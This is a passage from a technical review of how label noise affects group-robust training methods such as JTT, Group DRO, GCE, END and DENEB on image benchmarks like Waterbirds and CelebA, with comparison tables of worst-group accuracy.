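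Grouping examples by their given labels causes a more immediate problem. At 10% noise, most of the land photographs labelled "waterbird" show landbirds, yet Group DRO treats them all as one small group that needs more weight. If all four groups had equal weight, wrong labels would account for 32% of the total weight at 10% noise and 44% at 30% noise. Landbirds on land, the largest group in the data, would be affected most. At 30% noise, only 51% of their weight would be on correct labels.

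The scores of 54.3% and 52.2% fit this account, but they would also fit memorisation. Oh and colleagues' results for Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) suggest that the details of training also matter. SSA uses group-labelled validation images to train a predictor of the spurious feature, combines its predictions with the class labels to form groups, and then applies Group DRO. Its score fell from 88.7% with clean labels to 74.7% at 30% noise on Waterbirds, and from 89.9% to 63.2% on CelebA. Jo and colleagues take Group DRO's decline as a sign that SSA shares its weakness. The CelebA result supports this, but on Waterbirds SSA scored 22 points higher than their Group DRO at the same noise rate.

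Group DRO's worst scores are near 50%, whereas JTT's are near zero. One way to understand this gap comes from *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), which describes robust training as a game in which an adversary upweights examples and the model tries to keep its loss low. An adversary free to choose any high-loss examples can select the mislabelled ones, even though they share no simple feature. Group DRO's adversary can only upweight whole groups, so when groups are based on true labels, mislabelled examples never gain weight relative to the correctly labelled examples in their group. JTT isn't restricted to upweighting whole groups. The paper also covers CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the worst fraction of examples and has the same weakness as JTT.

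### Automatic feature reweighting

AFR trains a network by ERM, keeps its features fixed and refits only the last layer, with larger weights on examples that the first model predicted badly. It needs group labels only on the validation set, to choose how strongly to upweight. Wrong class labels can do harm when the network learns its features, again when AFR calculates the weights, and again when it refits the last layer.

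AFR retrains only one layer in its second stage, but between clean labels and 30% noise it still lost 35 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA, compared with 3 on CivilComments. Jo and colleagues explain that strong upweighting performs badly on a noisy validation set, so tuning favours nearly equal weights, which make the second stage resemble ERM. AFR also gives the classes equal total weight. This helps the groups that need it on CivilComments, where toxic comments are rarer than non-toxic ones for every identity. On Waterbirds, class balancing cannot favour waterbirds on land over the much larger number on water, because both are in the same class.

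AFR's result on CivilComments is good evidence for class balancing under noise, but it provides little evidence about high-loss upweighting, because tuning on the validation set had mostly turned that off.

### How much comes from the settings

Oh and colleagues took the baselines' hyperparameters from earlier studies, and Jo and colleagues followed the original papers. Those settings suit clean labels. By the calculation above, fifty copies of each misclassified image are far too many at 10% noise, so JTT collapsed partly because nobody had adjusted that number for noise.

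Ahn and Yun did adjust it. For their main comparison, they searched for each method's hyperparameters using a tenth of the noisy training data for validation. The scores are accuracy on test sets without the training correlation:

| Dataset | Minority share | Stated noise rate | ERM | JTT | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 10% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 29.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 50% | 70.1% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
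| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 25.4% | 23.8% | 24.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 50% | 31.9% | 24.5% | 29.7% |
| BAR | – | 10% | 54.4% | 55.7% | 53.6% |
| BFFHQ | – | 10% | 71.4% | 70.2% | 54.4% |

After tuning, JTT no longer collapsed, but outside Colored MNIST it gained at most about a point over ERM. LfF scored below ERM in all six experiments. Tuning can therefore prevent the most extreme failures, largely by limiting the upweighting, but it does not restore the methods' benefit on clean data.

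JTT's success on Colored MNIST may be related to the number of classes. With ten classes, the label errors on majority images are spread over nine wrong labels, and the correct label only has to outweigh each of them separately. By Ahn and Yun's formula, a stated noise rate of 10% makes 9% of labels wrong. JTT could then count each misclassified image up to 91 times before any one wrong label outweighed the correct one, compared with about 10 times in a two-class problem with the same share of wrong labels. But Corrupted CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, and JTT did not help there.

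Early stopping did not prevent the failure in Oh and colleagues' experiments. They chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the 2.7% comes from the epoch that scored best on that measure. The damage depends on which images the method repeats, not on repetition alone. When they chose images by the uncertainty of a noise-robust model and added each 100 times, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise was 81.8%.

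All these experiments add artificial noise, but Oh and colleagues also tried high-loss upweighting on their drug-binding measurements, which contain natural errors. They trained a model, picked the 500 examples with the highest loss and trained a second model with those examples repeated. On the Davis dataset, which has 30,056 measurements, the squared error in the worst group rose from 0.86 under ordinary training to 1.20. Results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.24. Still, the increase is consistent with the image experiments, and it doesn't depend on a noise rate that the experimenters chose.

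### Theory of Group DRO with arbitrary label noise

*Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) observes that distributionally robust optimisation is often very sensitive to outliers, and that earlier theory relied on convex losses and strong assumptions about the noise. Cao, Li and colleagues remove both restrictions for a very small model in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026). Their model is a single neuron, which predicts σ(w·x) for an input x, with a weight vector w and a fixed function σ. An adversary may corrupt the labels in any way. There are K known groups, and the aim is to minimise

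max_λ [Σᵢ λᵢ Eᵢ(σ(w·x) − y)² − ν d(λ, uniform)],

where Eᵢ is the average over group i and the group weights λᵢ add up to 1. The optional penalty ν d discourages very unequal weights.

If w* is the best neuron for this objective, their algorithm finds a ŵ that satisfies, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C · OPT + ε,

where OPT measures the error that w* itself leaves, ε is the chosen precision and C is a constant that does not depend on the number of groups or the dimension d of the input. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about d/ε² examples from each group, and the inputs must satisfy certain margin and concentration conditions. Corrupted labels can thus move the solution only by an amount proportional to the error that even the best neuron cannot avoid.

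The guarantee shows that training can focus on the worst group without becoming fragile. It also fits the view that memorisation causes much of the harm in large networks, because a single neuron with d weights can memorise little when each group has far more than d examples. But the algorithm differs from the standard Group DRO procedure that Jo and colleagues tested. It also receives separate samples from each group, so the guarantee does not cover a photograph whose wrong label has also put it in the wrong group. The bound also does not guarantee high accuracy when many labels are wrong. If labels are 0 or 1 and 10% are flipped at random, even the best possible predictor has a squared error of 0.09, and the bound multiplies that error by C, an unspecified factor greater than 1.

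## What benchmarks show about robust losses, group by group

Noise-robust losses do the opposite of upweighting high-loss examples, and the evidence against them so far is indirect. A more direct test is to train the same network on the same noisy data with cross-entropy and with a robust loss, then compare accuracy in each group. Few researchers have done this, and their results are mixed. GCE's worst-group accuracy was about the same as cross-entropy's on Waterbirds, somewhat higher on CelebA, and far lower on one version of Colored MNIST.

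### Four meanings of "hurt"

The claim that a robust loss hurts minority groups can mean several things. Suppose that, at the same noise rate, cross-entropy reaches 90% accuracy on average and 60% in the worst group, while a robust loss reaches 94% and 62%. There are four ways to judge the robust loss:

- Worst-group accuracy may be lower than under cross-entropy. Here it is 2 points higher.
- The gap between average and worst-group accuracy may be wider. Here it grows from 30 points to 32.
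- The worst group may gain less than the majority. Here the robust loss removes 40% of the errors on average, but only 5% of those in the worst group.
- Worst-group accuracy may be lower than under a method that uses group labels. If such a method reaches 80%, the robust loss falls 18 points short, and cross-entropy 20.

The robust loss fails three of these tests even though its worst-group accuracy is higher than cross-entropy's. Only a drop in worst-group accuracy would show that switching from cross-entropy hurt that group. The gap is a poor measure on its own, because a method can narrow it by making more mistakes on the majority.

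If gains are measured in percentage points, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widens exactly when the worst group gains less than the average. This may not hold if gains are measured as the share of errors removed, as in the example.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Oh and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with cross-entropy and with GCE under symmetric noise, starting from weights pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The ± figures show the spread between runs, rounded to whole points:

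| Dataset | Noise rate | Worst group, CE | Worst group, GCE | Average, CE | Average, GCE | Gap, CE | Gap, GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0% | 68.7% ± 1 | 67.4% ± 1 | 96.9% | 96.8% | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 64.8% ± 3 | 66.5% ± 3 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 29.7 | 28.0 |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 64.9% ± 5 | 65.1% ± 4 | 91.3% | 90.2% | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| Waterbirds | 30% | 62.9% ± 6 | 66.0% ± 7 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 26.4 | 22.5 |
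| CelebA | 0% | 48.7% ± 3 | 50.2% ± 3 | 95.2% | 95.6% | 46.5 | 45.4 |
| CelebA | 10% | 47.7% ± 1 | 52.4% ± 1 | 92.7% | 95.0% | 45.0 | 42.6 |
| CelebA | 20% | 48.0% ± 2 | 52.2% ± 2 | 89.1% | 94.1% | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| CelebA | 30% | 48.5% ± 1 | 52.6% ± 4 | 85.8% | 92.0% | 37.3 | 39.4 |

GCE has higher worst-group accuracy in every comparison but one of the eight, Waterbirds with clean labels, where it is 1.3 points lower. None of the Waterbirds differences means much. At 30% noise, GCE's 3.1-point advantage is about half the spread between runs. CelebA gives better evidence, especially at 10% noise, where GCE is 4.7 points ahead and the spread is only about 1 point for each loss.

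On CelebA at 30% noise, GCE raises average accuracy by 6.2 points and worst-group accuracy by 4.1, so both improve but the gap between them widens. The difference is much larger as a share of errors, since GCE removes 44% of errors overall but only 8% of those in the worst group. The worst group is presumably blond men, who make up less than 1% of the images and so barely affect the average.

The CelebA results also show that a narrow gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be misleading. The narrowest gap, 37.3 points, occurs with cross-entropy at 30% noise, because average accuracy fell by 9.4 points while worst-group accuracy hardly changed.

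A simple calculation explains this pattern. Suppose label noise only reverses a random fraction f of the model's test predictions. A group with accuracy a then scores a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f. For the average to fall from 95.2% to 85.8%, f has to be 10.4%. The same f would put the worst group at 49.0%, close to the measured 48.5%. The worst group's accuracy would barely change because about half of its predictions are already wrong, so random reversals correct about as many mistakes as they cause.

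Under GCE, the fall in average accuracy implies an f of only about 4%, which accounts for most of its advantage there. But fewer random reversals cannot explain the extra 4 points in the worst group. The network may rely less on gender, or it may answer "blond" more often for everyone, which would also raise accuracy for blond men. Accuracy in the other three groups would help distinguish these explanations, but the published table gives only the average and the worst group.

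Oh and colleagues conclude that GCE improves ordinary training under noise, but that "its group robustness is insufficient". They are comparing it with methods designed for groups, such as SSA, which uses group-labelled validation images. SSA's worst-group accuracy is higher than GCE's at every noise rate, by 21 points on clean Waterbirds and 40 on clean CelebA. At 30% noise, the gap shrinks to 9 points on Waterbirds and 11 on CelebA, mostly because SSA's accuracy falls.

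The verdict on GCE therefore depends on what "hurt" means:

| Test | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower worst-group accuracy than cross-entropy | with clean labels only | at no noise rate |
| Wider gap than cross-entropy | with clean labels only | at 20% and 30% noise |
| Worst group benefits less, by share of errors | with clean labels only | at every noise rate |
| Lower worst-group accuracy than SSA | at every noise rate | at every noise rate |

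In the comparison by Oh and colleagues, cross-entropy misclassifies about half of the worst group on CelebA even with clean labels. Its worst-group accuracy starts higher in Qiao and Low's comparison, where the sampling used group labels. The table from Oh and colleagues therefore shows that GCE does not make a biased network worse, but not how GCE would affect a network that had already learned to classify the minority well.

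### Data with a stronger correlation

Ahn and Yun tested more denoising methods, and their results are less favourable. They report accuracy on test sets without the training correlation. In the column headings, the first number is the minority's share of the training data and the second is the stated noise rate. Each score is an average of three runs:

| Method | Colored MNIST, 1%, 10% | Colored MNIST, 5%, 50% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1%, 10% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5%, 50% | BAR, 10% noise | BFFHQ, 10% noise |
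|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 39.2% | 70.1% | 25.4% | 31.9% | 54.4% | 71.4% |
| GCE | 19.5% | 73.5% | 25.0% | 30.7% | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 31.0% | 62.1% | 23.3% | 29.9% | – | – |
| Co-teaching | 41.9% | 76.6% | 25.1% | 26.8% | 55.0% | 69.3% |
| DivideMix | 20.5% | 33.7% | 18.9% | 22.0% | 52.0% | 72.2% |

Three other methods scored below cross-entropy in all four experiments on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. With these included, denoising scored below cross-entropy in 28 of 34 comparisons, although many of the differences are small.

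GCE most clearly hurt minority-group accuracy on Colored MNIST with a 1% minority, where it scored 19.5% and cross-entropy scored 39.2%, each with a spread of about 2 points. A model that used only colour would score about 10%. If a tenth of the test digits have their usual colour and both networks classify all of those correctly, accuracy on the rest is about 11% with GCE and 32% with cross-entropy.

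With a 5% minority and 50% noise, GCE scored 3.3 points higher than cross-entropy, but its spread was 7.6 points. This result is surprising if the harm depends only on the ratio of wrong labels to rare correct ones, because that ratio is worse in the 5% version than in the 1% version. The redrawing formula gives about 23,100 mislabelled majority digits and 1,490 correctly labelled minority digits in the 5% version (16 to 1), compared with about 4,800 and 490 in the 1% version (10 to 1).

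Two other differences could explain why GCE did better. The 5% version has three times as many correctly labelled minority digits. Its colours also agree with only 52% of the given labels, compared with 90% in the 1% version, so a model that uses only colour has much more loss left to reduce. By the sharpening formula with q = 0.7, such a model would give a minority digit's label a probability of about 5 in 10,000 in the 5% version and about 4 in 10 million in the 1% version. Ahn and Yun changed the minority share and the noise rate together, so we can't tell from their scores which mattered more.

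A stronger discount on high-loss examples did not always lower accuracy more. With a 1% minority, symmetric cross-entropy scored between cross-entropy and GCE, as its milder discount would suggest, but with a 5% minority it scored below both. Co-teaching, which discards high-loss examples altogether, did slightly better than cross-entropy on both versions of Colored MNIST. Yet it was among the methods Ahn and Yun tested when they found that denoising removed correctly labelled minority examples. Losing those examples does not necessarily make a network less accurate than one trained on all the data, wrong labels included.

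On the other datasets, GCE's effect was small. GCE scored 0.5 and 1.1 points below cross-entropy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 2 points above it on BAR. On BFFHQ it scored 2.9 points below, with a spread of 3 points. This BFFHQ task was to recognise gender, with age as the spurious feature. Lee and colleagues used the reverse version to study biased helpers.

### Rare subpopulations without a spurious feature

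More evidence comes from *long-tailed* data, in which a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to recognise the 20 broad classes in CIFAR-100, such as aquatic mammals, and measured accuracy separately for the 100 narrower classes within them, such as seals and dolphins. The largest narrow class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest, and 25.6% of the training labels were wrong. The test set was balanced and had clean labels.

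The experiments compared cross-entropy with two methods that can resist label noise. *Label smoothing* trains the model to give the label a probability slightly below 1 and spread the remainder over the classes. *Peer loss* subtracts the loss on randomly paired images and labels, which removes the benefit of fitting labels blindly.

Label smoothing and peer loss had opposite effects. Label smoothing had almost zero accuracy on subpopulations where cross-entropy scored below 50%, and beat cross-entropy on the others. Peer loss tended to lower accuracy on subpopulations where cross-entropy scored above 50%. These results are good evidence that a noise-robust method can help some subpopulations at the expense of others, which a single average would hide.

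The collapse on weak subpopulations under label smoothing is weaker evidence about GCE, which Wei and colleagues did not include in this comparison. Label smoothing hardly discounts improbable labels, so the collapse must have another cause. With 20 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, label smoothing trains the model toward a probability of 0.905 for the given label. An example whose given label has probability p = 0.05 therefore has a pull of 0.855, which is 90% of its pull under cross-entropy. Under GCE with q = 0.7, the figure is 12%.

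The overall effect also depended on the noise rate. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, again with a ratio of 100 to 1, label smoothing scored higher than cross-entropy at 20% symmetric noise (65.7% versus 61.8%) but lower at 50% (31.0% versus 36.4%). Peer loss scored lower than cross-entropy at both rates, with 42.1% at 20% noise and 33.1% at 50%. The test set has equal numbers of each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones in these averages.

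In another experiment, Wei and colleagues removed all the training images of one rare subpopulation and measured how accuracy changed in every subpopulation. The changes varied more when the labels were noisy. They conclude that rare subpopulations have more influence in noisy training, which would make discounting them more harmful. Some of the extra variation could arise because noisy training is less repeatable.

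Rarity and spurious correlation are different problems. A network may misclassify seals because it was trained on few of them, even if nothing in the pictures strongly suggests another class. A waterbird on land is also rare, but its background resembles that of thousands of landbirds. More pictures of seals would probably solve the first problem, but a network trained on many more waterbirds on land could still rely on the background if the number of landbirds on land grew in proportion.

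Rarity alone can make small-loss selection fail. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested Co-teaching on DermaMNIST, a skin-lesion image dataset, with 20% image-dependent label noise. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled image of two small classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Correctly labelled images in those classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset.

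GCE may fail in a similar way on the same data, even with clean labels. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) reports average accuracies on DermaMNIST of 73.2% for cross-entropy and 66.9% for both GCE and MAE. About 67% of the images belong to the largest class, so a network that always predicted that class would score about the same as the networks trained with GCE or MAE. This suggests that those networks learned almost nothing about the six smaller classes, though confirming it would require the accuracy for each class.

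### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares cross-entropy with GCE or MAE group by group on data with a spurious correlation. Jo and colleagues (2026) still describe the combination of label noise and spurious correlations as "largely underexplored". The comparison by Oh and colleagues therefore remains the most direct one available, but it dates from 2022 and covers one network and two datasets. Networks with more extensive pretraining may behave differently.

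*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) comes close to testing small-loss selection by group. A *coreset* is a small part of the training data used in place of the whole. One selection method scores each example by the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. With two classes, this score ranks examples in the same order as their loss.

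Coresets made of the highest-scoring (hardest) examples were the least biased, but in some settings they led to extremely low worst-group accuracy. Leaving out the hardest 3% raised worst-group accuracy in those settings, although it often made the coreset slightly more biased. Removing some high-loss examples can therefore help the worst group even when it leaves a smaller share of minority examples. The removed examples may have been mislabelled, ambiguous or too unusual to learn from, and the improvement alone doesn't show which. The baseline was also training on only the hardest examples, which is much more extreme than ordinary cross-entropy training.

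### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues do not report the q they used for GCE in this comparison. On CelebA it must have been well above zero, because GCE and cross-entropy differ by 6.2 points on average at 30% noise. On Waterbirds q may have been small, because the two losses scored so similarly.

A large q matters because, as *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) points out, GCE has no separate cross-entropy term. The choice of q could also explain the small effect on Corrupted CIFAR-10. When Ahn and Yun used GCE as the last step of their method, they selected q by search, which gave 0.3 for that dataset and 0.5 and 0.7 for the two versions of Colored MNIST. At q = 0.3, an example with p = 0.05 has 41% of the gradient it would have under cross-entropy, compared with 22% at 0.5 and 12% at 0.7. If the search gave a similar value for GCE alone, GCE would have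 been closer to cross-entropy on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

Pretraining may partly explain why GCE clearly harmed one network but not others. That network was small and started from random weights, while Oh and colleagues used a pretrained network, as did Ahn and Yun on every dataset except Colored MNIST. Pretrained features may already contain much of what a network would otherwise have to learn from minority examples. Pretraining cannot explain everything, because on Corrupted CIFAR-10 the pretrained network scored only 25% with cross-entropy, so it still relied heavily on the type of image damage, yet GCE made little difference.

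In the 1% version of Colored MNIST, colour gives the true class for 99% of the training digits. Only the remaining 1% require the network to learn shapes, and GCE gives those examples less weight. In CelebA, by contrast, gender alone can't separate blond from non-blond women. A network therefore has to learn what blond hair looks like from the 22,880 blond women in the training set, even if it ignores all 1,387 blond men. It can then apply some of that knowledge to men. This may be why GCE did no harm on CelebA, although blond men are as rare there as the minority on Colored MNIST.

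Waterbirds lies between these cases. The background predicts the correct label for 95% of the training images, but the network's pretrained features already distinguish many kinds of bird. The exceptions in Colored MNIST also fall into many more combinations of label and spurious feature than those in Waterbirds.

Oh and colleagues reported results from the best epoch rather than the last. Late in training, a model trained with cross-entropy memorises wrong labels, which should favour GCE, but it may also finally fit the minority examples, which should reduce or reverse that advantage. Reporting only the best epoch hides both effects, so the losses might rank differently at the end of the same runs.

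Oh and colleagues chose the epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. This protects the minority under either loss, because they could pick an epoch before the network relied too heavily on the spurious feature. It may also have lowered cross-entropy's average accuracy on CelebA, if the epochs that were best for blond men came after the network had started to memorise wrong labels.

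For each method, Ahn and Yun ran 30 trials with different settings and kept the one with the best accuracy on a validation set made from a tenth of the training data, with the same colour correlation and label noise as the rest. On the 1% version of Colored MNIST, a model that used only colour would match 90.1% of the validation labels, and one that recognised every digit would match 91.0%. The difference is about 54 of the 6,000 validation images, so validation accuracy would barely distinguish the two models.

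Cross-entropy had the same disadvantage, but GCE has an additional setting, q, that can be chosen badly. The search included q = 0.1, at which the gradient from an example with p = 0.05 is 74% as large as under cross-entropy. Someone who could measure minority accuracy would probably have chosen a small q and avoided much of the 20-point loss. But people who use a noise-robust loss often have no group labels and no clean validation data, so Ahn and Yun's procedure is the more realistic one, even if their dataset is artificial.

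None of these experiments changes one factor at a time. The most useful missing comparison would be to train networks with each loss on Colored MNIST, with minorities of 1% and 5% at the same noise rate and q fixed in advance, and report every group's accuracy at each epoch. Repeating it with pretrained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA would show whether the harm is specific to simple images and small networks.

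## Methods that try to separate rare examples from wrong labels

GCE and high-loss upweighting can't separate the mallard from the sparrow when a model relies on the background, because both methods use only the model's probability for the given label. Telling the two apart requires another signal, and researchers have tried the model's uncertainty, the labels of similar examples, the effect of each example on a small trusted set, and the distance from each example to known minority examples. All four signals depend on features that represent the bird, and most of the methods also need some photographs with reliable labels.

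### Uncertainty that ignores the label

The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how uncertain the model is. With two classes, it ranges from 0 for a fully confident prediction to 0.69 for an even split. The given label does not appear in the formula, so a wrong label affects the entropy only if training on it has changed the model.

Suppose a model relies mainly on the background but has also learned something about birds. Both cues in the sparrow's photograph suggest a landbird, so the model is confident and the entropy is low, even though the photograph is labelled "waterbird". In the mallard's photograph the cues conflict, so the entropy is high. A model that had learned only the background couldn't distinguish the two photographs. On the original Waterbirds counts, its entropy would be 0.08 for every land photograph and 0.42 for every water photograph. Upweighting its uncertain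 predictions would favour the water photographs, 85% of which show waterbirds and so follow the correlation.

Oh and colleagues use entropy in a method called END (entropy-based debiasing), which they support with a theorem about a linear model. In their setting, each example has many two-valued features. The features are independent within a class, and each is more common in one class than in the other. Label noise flips a fraction η < 1/2 of the labels. They prove that, with enough features, nearly all of the highest-entropy examples are among the least typical of their true class. Wrong labels are no more common among these examples than in the whole dataset.

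Label noise lowers a linear regression's confidence on every example but does not change their order from least to most confident. If the labels are coded as +1 and −1, flipping a fraction η of them multiplies the average label at every input by 1 − 2η. A regression on the noisy labels therefore has the same coefficients as one on clean labels, all multiplied by 1 − 2η. At 30% noise, every score shrinks to 40% of its clean value.

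But the theorem does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. A waterbird can be untypical because it stands among trees or because it is an odd-looking bird on an ordinary lake. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, which rules out memorisation.

Real networks introduce two problems, memorisation and overconfidence. With memorisation, a mislabelled example's entropy rises while the network is changing its prediction to fit the wrong label. With overconfidence, the mallard gets a low entropy because the network assigns a high probability to the wrong class. Oh and colleagues use MAE to counter memorisation, but MAE makes overconfidence worse. It pushes the more common label's probability to 1 whether the labels of similar photographs are split 60/40 or 99/1, so the entropy is zero in both cases.

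They therefore add a penalty on confident predictions, Σ p_k log p_k, which is the entropy with its sign reversed. If the penalty has weight λ and a fraction w_k of similar inputs have label k, the best probabilities become proportional to exp(2w_k/λ). With λ = 1, the 60/40 split gives an entropy of 0.67 and the 99/1 split 0.37, so the network can rank them again. The full method has four steps:

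1. Train a first network with MAE and the penalty, adding random noise to each update. Save the parameters at regular intervals and average the predictions of these snapshots.
2. Fit a gamma distribution to the entropies of the training examples, and select the examples in its upper tail.
3. Add many copies of the selected examples to the training set, with their given labels.
4. Train a second network on the enlarged set by ordinary ERM.

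On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, minority groups made up to 30% of the selected images, compared with 5% of the training set. The theorem suggests that about 30% of the selected labels were wrong. If so, most of the copies still had correct labels, unlike JTT's copies at the same noise rate.

END's worst-group accuracy barely changes with noise on Waterbirds, from 82.8% with clean labels to 81.8% at 30% noise. On CelebA it falls from 82.6% to 77.8%. This robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean data, where SSA scores about 6 points higher on Waterbirds and 7 on CelebA. SSA also scores higher on Waterbirds at 10% noise, with 87.2% against 84.2%, although, unlike END, it trains on group-labelled validation images.

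END's average accuracy on Waterbirds drops more, from 93.4% to 85.4%, which is 3 points lower than GCE's average at 30% noise. END removes no wrong labels, and its second network trains on all of them without a robust loss, so it has probably memorised many. On the Davis drug-binding data, END lowered the worst group's squared error from 0.86 to 0.79, a difference smaller than the spread between the ordinary runs.

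### Resampling first, denoising second

DENEB, the method of Ahn and Yun, also ranks examples by entropy, but it applies the robust loss in the last stage. It deliberately trains a biased first network. After a short warm-up with cross-entropy, DENEB fits a mixture of Gaussians to the losses at the start of each epoch and trains this network only on examples that probably belong to the low-loss cluster. This small-loss selection tends to discard minority examples along with wrong labels, so the network trains mostly on correctly labelled majority examples. Its predictions should therefore be confident when the usual cues in an image agree and uncertain when they conflict.

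The second step computes the entropy of each prediction and samples training examples with probability proportional to that entropy. The third step trains the final network on the sampled examples with GCE.

The order of resampling and denoising matters because denoising before resampling removes correctly labelled minority examples, as Ahn and Yun's audit showed. In their 1% version of Colored MNIST, mislabelled majority digits outnumber correctly labelled minority digits by 10 to 1. If the sampler draws each minority digit 50 times as often as each majority digit, the draws contain five correctly labelled minority digits for each mislabelled majority digit. The overall share of wrong labels is still 9%, because the sampler ignores labels.

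For GCE with q = 0.5, the sharpening formula gives a minority digit's label a pull of 0.012 in the original data and 0.070 in the resampled data if the model uses only colour. Each draw of a minority digit has about six times the pull, and resampling draws these digits far more often. This helps the network learn shapes, and after that GCE mainly discounts wrong labels.

The scores are accuracy on test sets without the training correlation:

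| Dataset | Minority share | Stated noise rate | Cross-entropy | GCE alone | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 10% | 39.2% | 19.5% | 91.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 50% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 94.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 26.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 50% | 31.9% | 30.7% | 35.3% |
| BAR | – | 10% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| BFFHQ | – | 10% | 71.4% | 68.5% | 75.2% |

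In the first row, GCE gives the worst score when used alone and the best score after resampling. This is the clearest evidence that GCE harmed minority digits in that dataset because they were so rare in training, rather than because of a problem in the loss that changing the data couldn't correct. However, these scores don't separate the effect of GCE from that of resampling.

Debiasing before denoising isn't enough if the debiasing step uses the labels. On Colored MNIST, Ahn and Yun replaced DENEB's weights with those of LfF, JTT and a later method similar to LfF, then ran the same denoising methods. DENEB's weights gave the best result with every denoising method.

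On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 1% minority, DENEB's gain of 0.6 points is within the variation between runs. The gain may be small because the objects are much harder to learn than the image damage. If the first network has learned almost nothing about objects, its uncertainty reflects the type of damage and is a poor indicator of whether the object usually appears with it. The BFFHQ result also comes from an easier test than the heading suggests, because only about 5% of the labels are wrong.

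### The labels of neighbouring examples

If most examples of a class lie close together in a network's feature space, a wrong label can be corrected using the labels of nearby examples. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* to make two methods more robust to label noise. Both methods are based on *last-layer retraining*, which refits only the network's last layer, as AFR's second stage does.

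RAD and SELF both start from errors measured against the given labels. RAD fits a heavily regularised classifier, collects the examples it gets wrong, and refits the last layer with extra weight on them. SELF collects the network's own errors, keeps those with the highest loss, balances the classes, and continues training the last layer on that set alone. Stromberg and colleagues point out that a robust loss in the first stage can't help, because mislabelled examples still count as errors, as they do in JTT.

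To fix this, they first replace each example's label with the majority label among its k nearest neighbours. RAD or SELF then uses the new labels in place of the originals. One round of voting is usually enough. If all the neighbours belong to the same true class and 30% of labels are wrong, a vote among 11 neighbours is wrong 7.8% of the time, and a vote among 51 is wrong 0.14% of the time.

Nearest-neighbour methods need more neighbours as the noise rate η rises. Stromberg and colleagues use an existing bound on the error of nearest-neighbour classifiers to find that the best number of neighbours, k, grows in proportion to (R* + η/(1 − 2η))², where R* is the lowest error any classifier could reach. If R* is close to zero, the best k at 30% noise is 36 times the best k at 10%. The best k also rose with the noise rate in their experiments. But a large k is risky when a class forms several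 small clusters, as on Colored MNIST, because the vote then includes examples from the other class.

These are the worst-group accuracies with and without label spreading, which the names mark with "kNN":

| Dataset | Method | Clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds | kNN-RAD | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
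| Waterbirds | SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Waterbirds | kNN-SELF | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA | kNN-RAD | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| CelebA | SELF | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| CelebA | kNN-SELF | 83.5% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 74.0% |

The improvement is large, but the test is easy. Stromberg and colleagues assume that the network learned its features from clean labels, and they add noise only to the data used for the last layer, which is half of the validation set. On Waterbirds, bird and background are uncorrelated in that set, so the noisy data lacks the spurious correlation, which is the hardest part of the problem.

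The features matter because the vote can also replace correct labels with wrong ones. If the features reflect the background strongly enough, the mallard's neighbours will be other land photographs. In the Waterbirds validation set, 22% of land photographs show waterbirds, so with enough neighbours the vote would relabel the mallard as a landbird even without noise. In the training set, the share is 1.6%. Stromberg and colleagues argue, citing earlier work, that features are fairly robust to label noise. Jo and colleagues tested this by running kNN-RAD with noise in every training stage. At 30% noise, it scored 68.9% on Waterbirds and 70.2% on CelebA, which is 18 and 9 points lower than with clean features. Clean features therefore accounted for much of the original result, unless the rerun used less suitable settings.

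### Influence on a trusted set

A more direct test is whether giving an example more weight improves the model on a small set of examples with reliable labels and known groups. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, GSR, on this test.

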